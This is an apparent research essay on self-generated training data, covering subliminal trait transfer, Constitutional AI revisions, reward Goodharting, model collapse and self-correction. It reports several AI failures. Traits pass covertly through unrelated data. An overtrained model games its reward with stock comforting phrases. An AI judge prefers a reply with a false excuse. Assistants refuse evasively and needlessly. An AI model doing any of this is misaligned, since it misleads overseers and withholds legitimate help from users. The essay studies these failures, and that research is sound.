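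According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's group found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Open models gave less consistent results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the effect appeared only for the cat, penguin, panda and phoenix among the animals they tried.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A simplified version of the argument needs only one training step. Let the shared weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's token scores, on some text, with respect to its weights. On that text, the teacher's scores differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference,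 its weights change by $\eta J^\top J\delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

$$\delta \cdot \left(\eta J^\top J\delta\right) = \eta\,\|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, whatever the text is about. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore pushes its weights towards the teacher's, which may also transfer the trait. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different $J$, and there is no particular reason for its step to line up with $\delta$. The argument covers one small step and doesn't establish how large the overlap is. The overlap may be far too small to affect the student's statements about animals.

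### How general is the effect?

Nief and colleagues found it fragile. They trained students with LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling factor, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and rows in $A$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while its rank-8 adapter has only 65,536.

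The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training, Qwen named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. A preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which updates every weight.

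The effect also depended on the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. In one version, the researchers trained the student with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. At rank 8, this student named the wolf 97.9% of the time when tested with the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time with Qwen's usual prompt. When the researchers trained with the usual prompt and then switched the adapter on only at the word "Qwen", most of the effect remained. Switching it on everywhere except that word produced very little of the effect.

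Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internal activations in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations, and the average shift works as a steering vector. The student's activations moved in much the same direction during training. Undoing that movement removed more than half of the student's new preference.

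This account predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that the better a vector worked for direct steering, the more of the preference the student acquired (a rank correlation of about 0.75). Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect did not transfer. The account also offers a reason why traits transfer poorly between different models, since a direction that means "cat" in one model may not mean anything in another. Like Nief's group, Blank and colleagues saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning, which they tested in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. However, only Blank and colleagues found the effect in Llama 3.1.

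Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found transfer under full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with only 160 million parameters. They also found it between models with different starting weights. To rule out chance, they counted a run as a transfer only if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

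| Pythia teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The transfer therefore does not require a shared starting model, but it was far stronger with one in these experiments. The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary fine-tuning may produce less transfer.

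Word frequencies alone may carry some of the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. Students in the Pythia family still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, but those in the OLMo family acquired only 5% to 36%. Shuffling the numbers had largely removed the effect in Cloud's experiments with a larger chat model.

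A student model can pick up a teacher's preference without training on text the teacher wrote. In another experiment, the student wrote the training text and the teacher supplied only its token probabilities, much as in on-policy self-distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, even with animal words filtered out of the text. Most of the signal seems to have come from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, because leaving those names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer in a related test. Training on the model's own current answers protects against some kinds of forgetting, but it evidently doesn't prevent this kind of transfer.

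### Could it happen in Constitutional AI?

No one appears to have tested critique-and-revision data for hidden traits, so what follows is inference. SL-CAI and its helpful-only generator come from the same pretrained model. This matches the first row of the table above, where Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher from a pretrained model and trained a fresh copy of that model as the student.

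Bai and colleagues did not want SL-CAI to acquire the generator's readiness to help with anything. The revisions explicitly counter this trait. But the training set also included about 270,000 unrevised answers to ordinary requests, and these might pass on some of the generator's compliance, just as the lists of numbers passed on a love of cats. SL-CAI was less harmless than the model trained on human preference labels, but the two models differed in many other ways, so this is not evidence of a hidden trait.

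Other facts make strong transfer less likely. Bai and colleagues set their learning rate at half the pretraining rate, which suggests that they updated all the weights, and two of the three groups found no transfer of preferences under those conditions. The third group did find transfer, but in a model about 325 times smaller than the one Bai and colleagues used. Revisions also contain plain statements of the desired behaviour, which should outweigh a faint signal in the opposite direction. However, Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose, so transfer is not limited to lists of numbers.

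A developer could test this by producing the ordinary answers with two models, one helpful-only and one already trained to avoid harm, and using the same revisions with both. If the SL-CAI model trained with the helpful-only model's answers complied with more harmful requests, the ordinary answers would be responsible. To find out whether the trait was hidden, the developer would also have to rule out visible differences in tone and willingness between the two sets of answers.

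If the generator and the trained model are the same, $\delta$ is zero, and the answers can't transmit a trait that the model doesn't already have. Any new trait would have to come from the guidance in the prompt. By this argument, a closely related model with an unwanted trait is a riskier generator than either the model itself or an unrelated model.

The guidance may also have hidden effects. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, an instruction in the teacher's prompt changed its activations, and the student learned the change from text that did not mention the instruction. A constitutional principle is also an instruction in a prompt, so SL-CAI might absorb more of a principle than its training answers express. This would help if the principle is well written and do harm if it makes the generator timid or preachy.

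### Flaws that come from people

Models copy the habits of human writers in the same way. For instance, the short human-written answers in Dolly may have made Yang and colleagues' model too brief.

When many people write the demonstrations, one writer's habit affects only a small share of the data. If 40 contractors each write an equal share of the answers and one of them ends every answer with a proverb, 2.5% of the answers end that way. If one model with the same habit generates all the answers, every answer could end with a proverb. But contractors working from the same instructions can also make the same mistake, and using many writers doesn't make a shared mistake less common.

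Something similar happened with Anthropic's earlier assistant, although its crowdworkers supplied preference labels, not demonstrations. Bai and colleagues asked them to choose the more harmless of two responses. A flat refusal is about as harmless as a response can be, so the workers rewarded it. The trained assistant often declined to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers suspect that asking workers to pick the more *harmful* response at some stages also contributed.

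The instruction for the Constitutional AI evaluations favoured explained objections. The model trained on the older labels scored lower on harmlessness under this instruction in the later stages of its training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The earlier instruction, under which workers produced those labels, had rewarded evasiveness. That instruction was at least partly at fault, and people writing demonstrations under it might well have produced the same flat refusals.

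AI judges can make this mistake too. In the bank-robber example, Zhang's fine-tuned model gave two replies. One explained that robbery has serious consequences and is nothing to celebrate. The other apologised and claimed that an answer would take an immense amount of research, although Llama had already produced a list before the revision. When asked to choose the less harmful reply, GPT-4o chose the one with the false excuse.

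### Stock phrases from the reward

One flaw in Constitutional AI's final models came mostly from too much reinforcement learning, though it looks inherited from the model's revisions. When Bai and colleagues trained the model, called RL-CAI, for too long, it became too harsh with some users and added comforting stock phrases, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then assured the user that they were valued and worthy.

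Bai and colleagues describe this as Goodharting, in which a model raises its score by exploiting an imperfect measure of quality. A short calculation shows how a reward can spread a phrase that the supervised data hardly contain. With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and then rescales the results. Suppose 1% of SL-CAI's replies contain a comforting formula, and the reward for it corresponds to a factor of 1,000. The share after training is

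$$\frac{0.01 \times 1000}{0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99} \approx 91\%$$

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces sometimes, so the revisions may have supplied the original 1%. The other 90 percentage points would come from the reward. Removing the phrase from the revisions would therefore help little, unless the model then stopped producing it entirely.

The researchers' remedies changed the reward. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusing or overreacting responses, and drew on all 16 principles when labelling pairs. When the AI judge reasoned step by step, it tended to be almost certain of its choice, so they limited its stated probability to between 40% and 60%. If the judge prefers one response with probability $p$, a reward model trained on that label learns to score it about $\ln(p/(1-p))$ higher than the other. This difference is 4.6 when $p$ is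 0.99 and 0.4 when $p$ is 0.6, so the limit prevents any phrase from gaining a very large advantage from a single comparison.

### Training on model output for many generations

"Model collapse" usually means that text becomes less varied and less like what people write over several generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Zhang uses the term for the loops of endless pleasantries in individual answers, which appeared after a single round of self-training.

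*Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) treats the slow decline as a form of forgetting. A model's own samples contain no information that is new to it, so a learner that forgets nothing should make the same predictions, on average, after training on them. Exact Bayesian updating has this property, but gradient descent on a neural network does not. The researchers call their explanation tautological because they define forgetting as any such change. It explains why self-training tends to do damage, but not how fast.

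A toy calculation gives an idea of the speed. Suppose each generation trains on $n$ answers sampled from the one before, and reproduces the proportions in its training data exactly. Let $V$ be the probability that two answers to the same request are of different kinds. Each round of sampling loses a little variety by chance, and a rare kind of answer that drops out can't return. After $g$ generations,

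$$V_g = V_0\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^g$$

With 100 answers per generation, 37% of the original variety remains after 100 generations. With four answers to each request, as in Constitutional AI, 24% would remain after five generations. The second figure is too low, because a real model also learns from its answers to similar requests.

Adding outside data changes the result. Zhang cites work by Kazdan and colleagues, who found that developers can avoid or limit collapse, depending on how they mix or filter synthetic and real data. In the toy model, suppose a fraction $m$ of every generation's data comes fresh from the original source. Variety then settles at a constant share of its original level:

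$$\frac{V_\infty}{V_0} = 1-\frac{1}{n\left[1-(1-m)^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\right]}$$

With 100 answers and 10% original data, this is 95%. Keeping all the earlier data works even better. If the first 100 answers stay in the training set and every generation adds 100 more, the loss never exceeds about 0.6%.

The original Constitutional AI procedure used one generation of revisions, so this kind of collapse had little chance to occur. The risk would be greater if a developer had each new assistant write the revisions for its successor. Human demonstrations would count as outside data even if they made up only a small part of the set, but the unrevised helpfulness answers would not, since a model wrote those too.

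Mixing human-written answers into the revision data preserves variety better than it removes a systematic habit. If revision adds a needless warning to 10% of the answers that lack one, and each model fully learns from revisions of its predecessor's answers, the warning eventually appears in every answer. If 10% of the training data are human-written answers without the warning, the share of the model's answers that contain it still rises, leveling off at 47%.

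## What can self-revision teach a model?

Self-revision can teach a model to do unprompted what its generator already does when prompted. It can't supply facts that are in neither the generator nor the prompt. Human writers and stronger models can supply them, but a model trained on unfamiliar facts may start to get questions wrong that it used to get right.

### The price of closeness

Suppose a user can't pay his electricity bill and asks how to bypass the meter, and the model's first draft explains how. A revision can warn about electrocution, point out that bypassing the meter is theft and suggest a payment plan, because pretraining text covers all of this. A contractor from an advice charity could add that a hardship fund opened last month, or that people who ask this have often been cut off already and need help the same day. The model can't discover either point by criticising its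 own draft.

Information theory makes the limit exact. Let $F$ be the name of the new fund, and let $I(A;B)$ be the mutual information between two things, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The revision $y$ depends only on the generator $G$, the request $x$, the worked examples $e$, the critique and revision requests $q$ and $r$, and random sampling. By a standard result called the data processing inequality,

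$$I(F;\,y) \le I(F;\;G, x, e, q, r)$$

If the right-hand side is zero, the revision can name the fund only by luck, however many rounds the program runs.

The right-hand side includes the prompt, though, and people write part of that prompt. A principle that mentioned the fund would introduce it into thousands of revisions. Sixteen short principles can therefore add new norms, but not thousands of local facts. Anthropic's newer procedure leaves room for more information because it gives the rewriting model a relevant section of a long constitution.

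A model can correct many faults in a draft without outside information. In the wifi example, the generator already had the information that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy, but it had learned to comply anyway. For a fault like this, a critique request is enough to produce the better answer.

### Is a fault easier to recognise than to avoid?

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. In Boolean satisfiability, the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that a formula comes out true. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, but checking one of them takes a single pass through the formula. A model also writes its answer one token at a time and can't go back, but it writes its critique with the whole answer in context.

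Revision can also spoil a good answer. If a share $a$ of the drafts are right, revision corrects a share $f$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)f - as$$

The critic has to be more selective when the drafts are better. If half the drafts are right, revision helps when the share of wrong drafts it corrects, $f$, is larger than the share of right drafts it spoils, $s$. If 90% are right, $f$ has to be more than nine times $s$.

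*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) measured these outcomes for five models that revised their answers without outside feedback. Besides SAT, it used BBEH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). On these two, the models wrote a critique before revising, as in Constitutional AI. The middle columns below show the published results converted into shares of the wrong and right drafts.

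| Task and model | Right before | Wrong drafts corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | 65.0% |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 73% | 0% | 93.6% |
| BBEH, open answers, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 22% | 7% | 47.0% |
| BBEH, multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

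In the last row, accuracy rose even though the model changed most of its right answers. It started with so few right answers that almost any change could help, so the gain is weak evidence that it recognised its mistakes.

Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check an answer in each BBEH subtask. Subtasks rated easier to check tended to gain more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65). Subtasks that were hard to check and needed little reasoning, such as recommending films, gained little or got worse.

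Some qualities of a reply to a harmful request are easier to check than others. A critic can easily check whether an answer explains how to bypass a meter. Checking whether the answer describes the law correctly is harder, and there is no clear test of whether its tone is preachy. Stav and colleagues didn't study long-form writing, so their results don't settle how well revision improves legal accuracy or tone.

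One of their word games suggests that revision can make answers worse. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved at least slightly. Bai and colleagues' critique requests focus more on finding faults, so they could encourage the same needless changes.

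### The earlier doubts about self-correction

Stav and colleagues cite earlier, more pessimistic research. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that unfair evaluations had exaggerated the benefits of self-revision. Some earlier successes had depended on telling the model whether its answer was right.

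Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could recognise wrong answers. They collected answers from Google's PaLM 2 models and chose convincing mistakes. On school maths problems, larger models were better at judging their own answers. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, models of every size did about as well as random guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that a second look can catch a slip in arithmetic, but that a model with a false belief will apply it again when it checks the answer, which is what worries critics of self-revision.

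The PaLM 2 models had no training after pretraining, and newer assistants are much more capable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports substantial gains both from self-correction alone and from correction with outside sources, though results were steadier with outside sources. *Beyond Output Critique* (2026) still describes self-generated feedback as brittle and mostly suited to large models, and finds that small models correct themselves more reliably with guidance from larger ones.

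*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as a model repeatedly corrects itself, its uncertainty falls and its performance settles at a stable level. That level may still be poor, since a model can also become more certain of a mistake.

### Constitutional AI in four small models

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested critique and revision on harmful requests, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' refusal behavior through abliteration, which suppresses one direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusal. This made the models similar to Bai and colleagues' helpful-only generator.

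Each model answered 90 harmful prompts from HarmBench, 15 from each of six categories, then criticised and rewrote each answer once. The researchers used one general critique request instead of drawing principles at random, and in it they told the model to recommend a refusal if necessary. In the revision request, they also told it to decline politely if the question itself was harmful. They didn't fine-tune any model on the results.

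The paper gives the harm rates only in a chart, but its text describes how the models differed. The last two columns show test scores before and after abliteration.

| Model | Harm reduction | Usual failure | Everyday moral judgements | Recognising illegal activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Strongest | Both kinds | 56.8% → 56.2% | 77.8% → 77.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Strong | Added warnings but kept the harmful content | 60.2% → 59.4% | 86.0% → 83.8% |
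| Gemma-2-9B | Limited | Missed the harm | 73.7% → 71.8% | 88.6% → 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Limited | Missed the harm | 73.7% → 53.7% | 89.8% → 82.1% |

The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, removed all harmful content in several categories. But each category had only 15 requests, so a model that still gave harmful answers 18% of the time would have about a 5% chance of giving none.

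When Gemma and Qwen missed the harm, their critiques sometimes suggested ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but then added a warning and kept the instructions. In the meter example, its revision might tell the user that the work is dangerous and illegal, then list the steps. Training on that revision would teach a model to give the steps along with the warning.

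The multiple-choice scores suggest that the models had knowledge that did not show up in their critiques. Qwen recognised most illegal activities when it had options to choose from. On everyday moral judgements, where random guessing scores 50%, it nearly always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. Chacón Menke and Tan conclude that the models had this knowledge and that better prompts might bring it out. The DeepSeek model reduced harm the most despite having the lowest score for recognising illegal activities, so a recognition test is a poor guide to how well a model will criticise its own answers.

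Abliteration may account for part of the difference between models. It damaged Qwen's general abilities as well as its refusals, lowering its score on a short set of maths problems by 9.2 points, compared with 0.2 for Llama. Qwen's weak critiques may therefore be due more to the abliteration than to the model's size or design. Bai and colleagues avoided this problem because they had never trained their helpful-only model to refuse.

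### Training on facts the model does not know

A human answer can add knowledge, but the model has to learn it without losing what it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with short factual questions, such as where a town is or who founded a magazine. They counted a fact as unknown if the pretrained PaLM 2-S model never gave it in 170 attempts using ten different prompts. They then fine-tuned the model on known and unknown facts in varying proportions and tested it on other questions.

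The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on the test questions. A simple linear formula explained 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the training set, and accuracy is in percent. If half the training facts are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its score should fall to about 36.4%.

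The damage was worst when all the training facts were unknown to the model. Accuracy on test questions that the original model had reliably answered was 95.6% when training stopped at its best point and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Stopping at the best point, usually after 5 to 10 epochs, made unknown facts almost harmless, but the model had learned few of them by then. A developer who pays experts for new facts and then trains briefly may get little benefit from them.

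Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on facts the model sometimes got right led to higher overall accuracy (43.6%) than training on facts it always got right (40.5%). Self-written answers may also be less effective as training data if the generator includes only facts it already gets right reliably.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) finds that a fine-tuned model's wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the training answers for unfamiliar examples. If those training answers are confident statements, the model learns to answer unfamiliar questions confidently. Developers can instead pair such examples with "I don't know", which makes the model more honest but doesn't teach it the new fact.

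Even a few unfamiliar facts can make a model much less accurate on facts it has already learned, if they make up a whole category of the training data. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented people with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They replaced all the training facts of one kind, such as universities, with facts the model had never seen. After three epochs, accuracy on other, previously learned facts of that kind had fallen by more than half. It fell much less when some known facts of the same kind stayed in the training set, and adding a few known facts near the end of training also helped. If contractors write answers about local services, this suggests including some services the model already knows.

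### Learning new facts without losing old ones

The damage seems avoidable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown ones. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable.

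Kaplan and colleagues then added a penalty on D(earlier model‖new model), calculated on the training examples. The earlier model was a copy that had trained for one epoch on known facts only. They call this self-distillation, although the model doesn't write any training answers. With the penalty, accuracy on the other known facts fell by only 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well as before. Training only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, also protected old knowledge, but the model learned only 1% of the new facts.

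The researchers traced the damage to new names that resembled old ones. They combined parts of real place names into invented ones, such as "Bergadena", and taught the model which country each place was in. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million invented names, but by no more than 4 points when random codes replaced those names. Teaching a model about a new hardship fund with a name like those of existing charities might interfere with what it knows about those charities, though one fund is a much smaller change than a million places.

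Kaplan and colleagues also tested the penalty on 15,000 Alpaca instructions, where facts appear only incidentally. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, while fine-tuning with the penalty reduced it by 1.7 points and produced a model that followed instructions slightly better.

These results weaken one argument against human-written answers, because a developer may be able to add new facts while limiting the damage. They also show that a stronger model's answers can cause the same problem, since they can contain facts that a smaller model hasn't learned. Self-revisions mostly avoid the problem by adding nothing new. But all four studies concern factual questions, and none tested whether unfamiliar norms or unusual cases do similar damage.

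### How much human writing is enough?

In 2023, two projects at Meta found that a small number of good human answers could be enough to train a chat model. *Llama 2* describes how Meta set aside millions of examples from public datasets and commissioned its own, stopping at 27,540 because tens of thousands were enough for good results. The quality of the final model depended noticeably on which company supplied the writers.

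The developers then compared 180 human answers with answers from the model they had fine-tuned. To their surprise, the model's answers were often competitive, and they decided to spend more of the annotation budget on preference labels. The comparison suggests that after a certain point, more answers of the same kind add little. It doesn't show that the model could have done as well without human answers, because it had learned from them.

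One example in *Llama 2* shows how a writer can also add a debatable norm. A user asks for a brutal roast of himself, with swearing. The human-written answer refuses, on the grounds that vulgar or hurtful language is never acceptable, and recommends kinder humour. Many people would see no harm in insulting someone at their own request. A model trained on many such answers would learn one writer's strictness along with the intended caution.

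LIMA, the model that Zhou and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, needed even less data. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. They rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. In experiments with a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind did not clearly help.

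Zhou and colleagues also compared LIMA with an early version of Claude, which Anthropic had trained with Constitutional AI. LIMA's answers were at least as good as Claude's in 46% of cases. This comes close to comparing human demonstrations with Constitutional AI, but only 30 of the 300 test prompts were sensitive, the models differed, and Claude's training included reinforcement learning.

LIMA's safety results are less impressive. It answered 80% of the sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Its training data included just 13 examples of problematic requests, so this is a weak test of what a model could learn from several thousand good human-written refusals.

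### Imitating a stronger model

A stronger model can supply content and wording without human writers. Sharma and colleagues tested this with requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They fine-tuned several pretrained models on answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Claude. Separately, they fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the requests, then used preferences from GPT-4 or Claude for the other 90%.

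For most models, preference training raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. Fine-tuning on answers from GPT-4 or Claude worked at least as well in every case, even though the model that supplied the preferences also judged the final test, which should have favoured preference training.

A simulation by Sharma and colleagues illustrates why imitating a teacher can work better than learning from comparisons. The simulation had 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. The teacher's answers were centred around the 80th percentile, and the student's around the 40th. They trained one copy of the student on 500,000 of the teacher's answers and another on 500,000 comparisons between pairs of the student's own answers. The copy that imitated the teacher did better on average.

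Self-revision is less restricted than preference training because a critique can lead the model to an answer it would almost never give otherwise. A company training the most capable model available also has no stronger model for it to imitate.

### What each mixed design takes from outside

Mixed designs try to add knowledge while keeping most of the model's own wording. They differ in how much of each comes from outside.

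| Design | Content from outside | Wording from outside | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | Principles and worked examples | Phrases the generator copies from them | The critic shares the writer's blind spots |
| People edit the model's drafts | Corrections, new facts, norms and cases | The edited passages | Editors may overlook fluent mistakes |
| A stronger model edits the revisions | Corrections and facts that the stronger model knows | The edited passages | The editor may add its own habits and errors |
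| The trained model rewords human answers | Nearly everything | Names, figures and copied phrases | Rewording may drop or change the content |

In the meter example, a human editor could keep most of a 150-token revision and add one 25-token sentence about the hardship fund. The model would still have written at least five sixths of the wording, and the new sentence would add information unavailable to the model. If editing took two minutes per answer (an invented figure), editing one answer for each of Bai and colleagues' 182,831 harmful requests would take about 6,100 hours, or roughly a year's work for three people. Llama 2 and LIMA suggest that far fewer edited answers might be enough.

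A stronger model could do the same job faster, but it could mention the fund only if the fund appeared in its training data or prompt. Luo and colleagues found that larger models were generally good at judging smaller models' answers, which is some evidence that a stronger model would catch ordinary mistakes. How much it adds depends on its instructions. Zhang's clean-up of revisions, for instance, added no new content.

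Having the trained model reword human answers keeps their outside content while putting it in language familiar to the model, and this reduced forgetting in experiments by Yang and colleagues. But unfamiliar facts remain unfamiliar after rewording. The fund's name is as improbable in the model's sentence as in the contractor's, so a developer might still need something like the penalty Kaplan and colleagues used. A simple program could check that the rewording kept the name and phone number, but not that the surrounding advice was still right.

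A developer could choose between these designs by having people edit a few hundred revisions, then asking the generator a direct question about each point they changed. If it answers correctly, it already had the knowledge, and a better principle might be enough to get the generator to use it when revising. If it doesn't, the correction has to come from a person, a stronger model or a document in the prompt.
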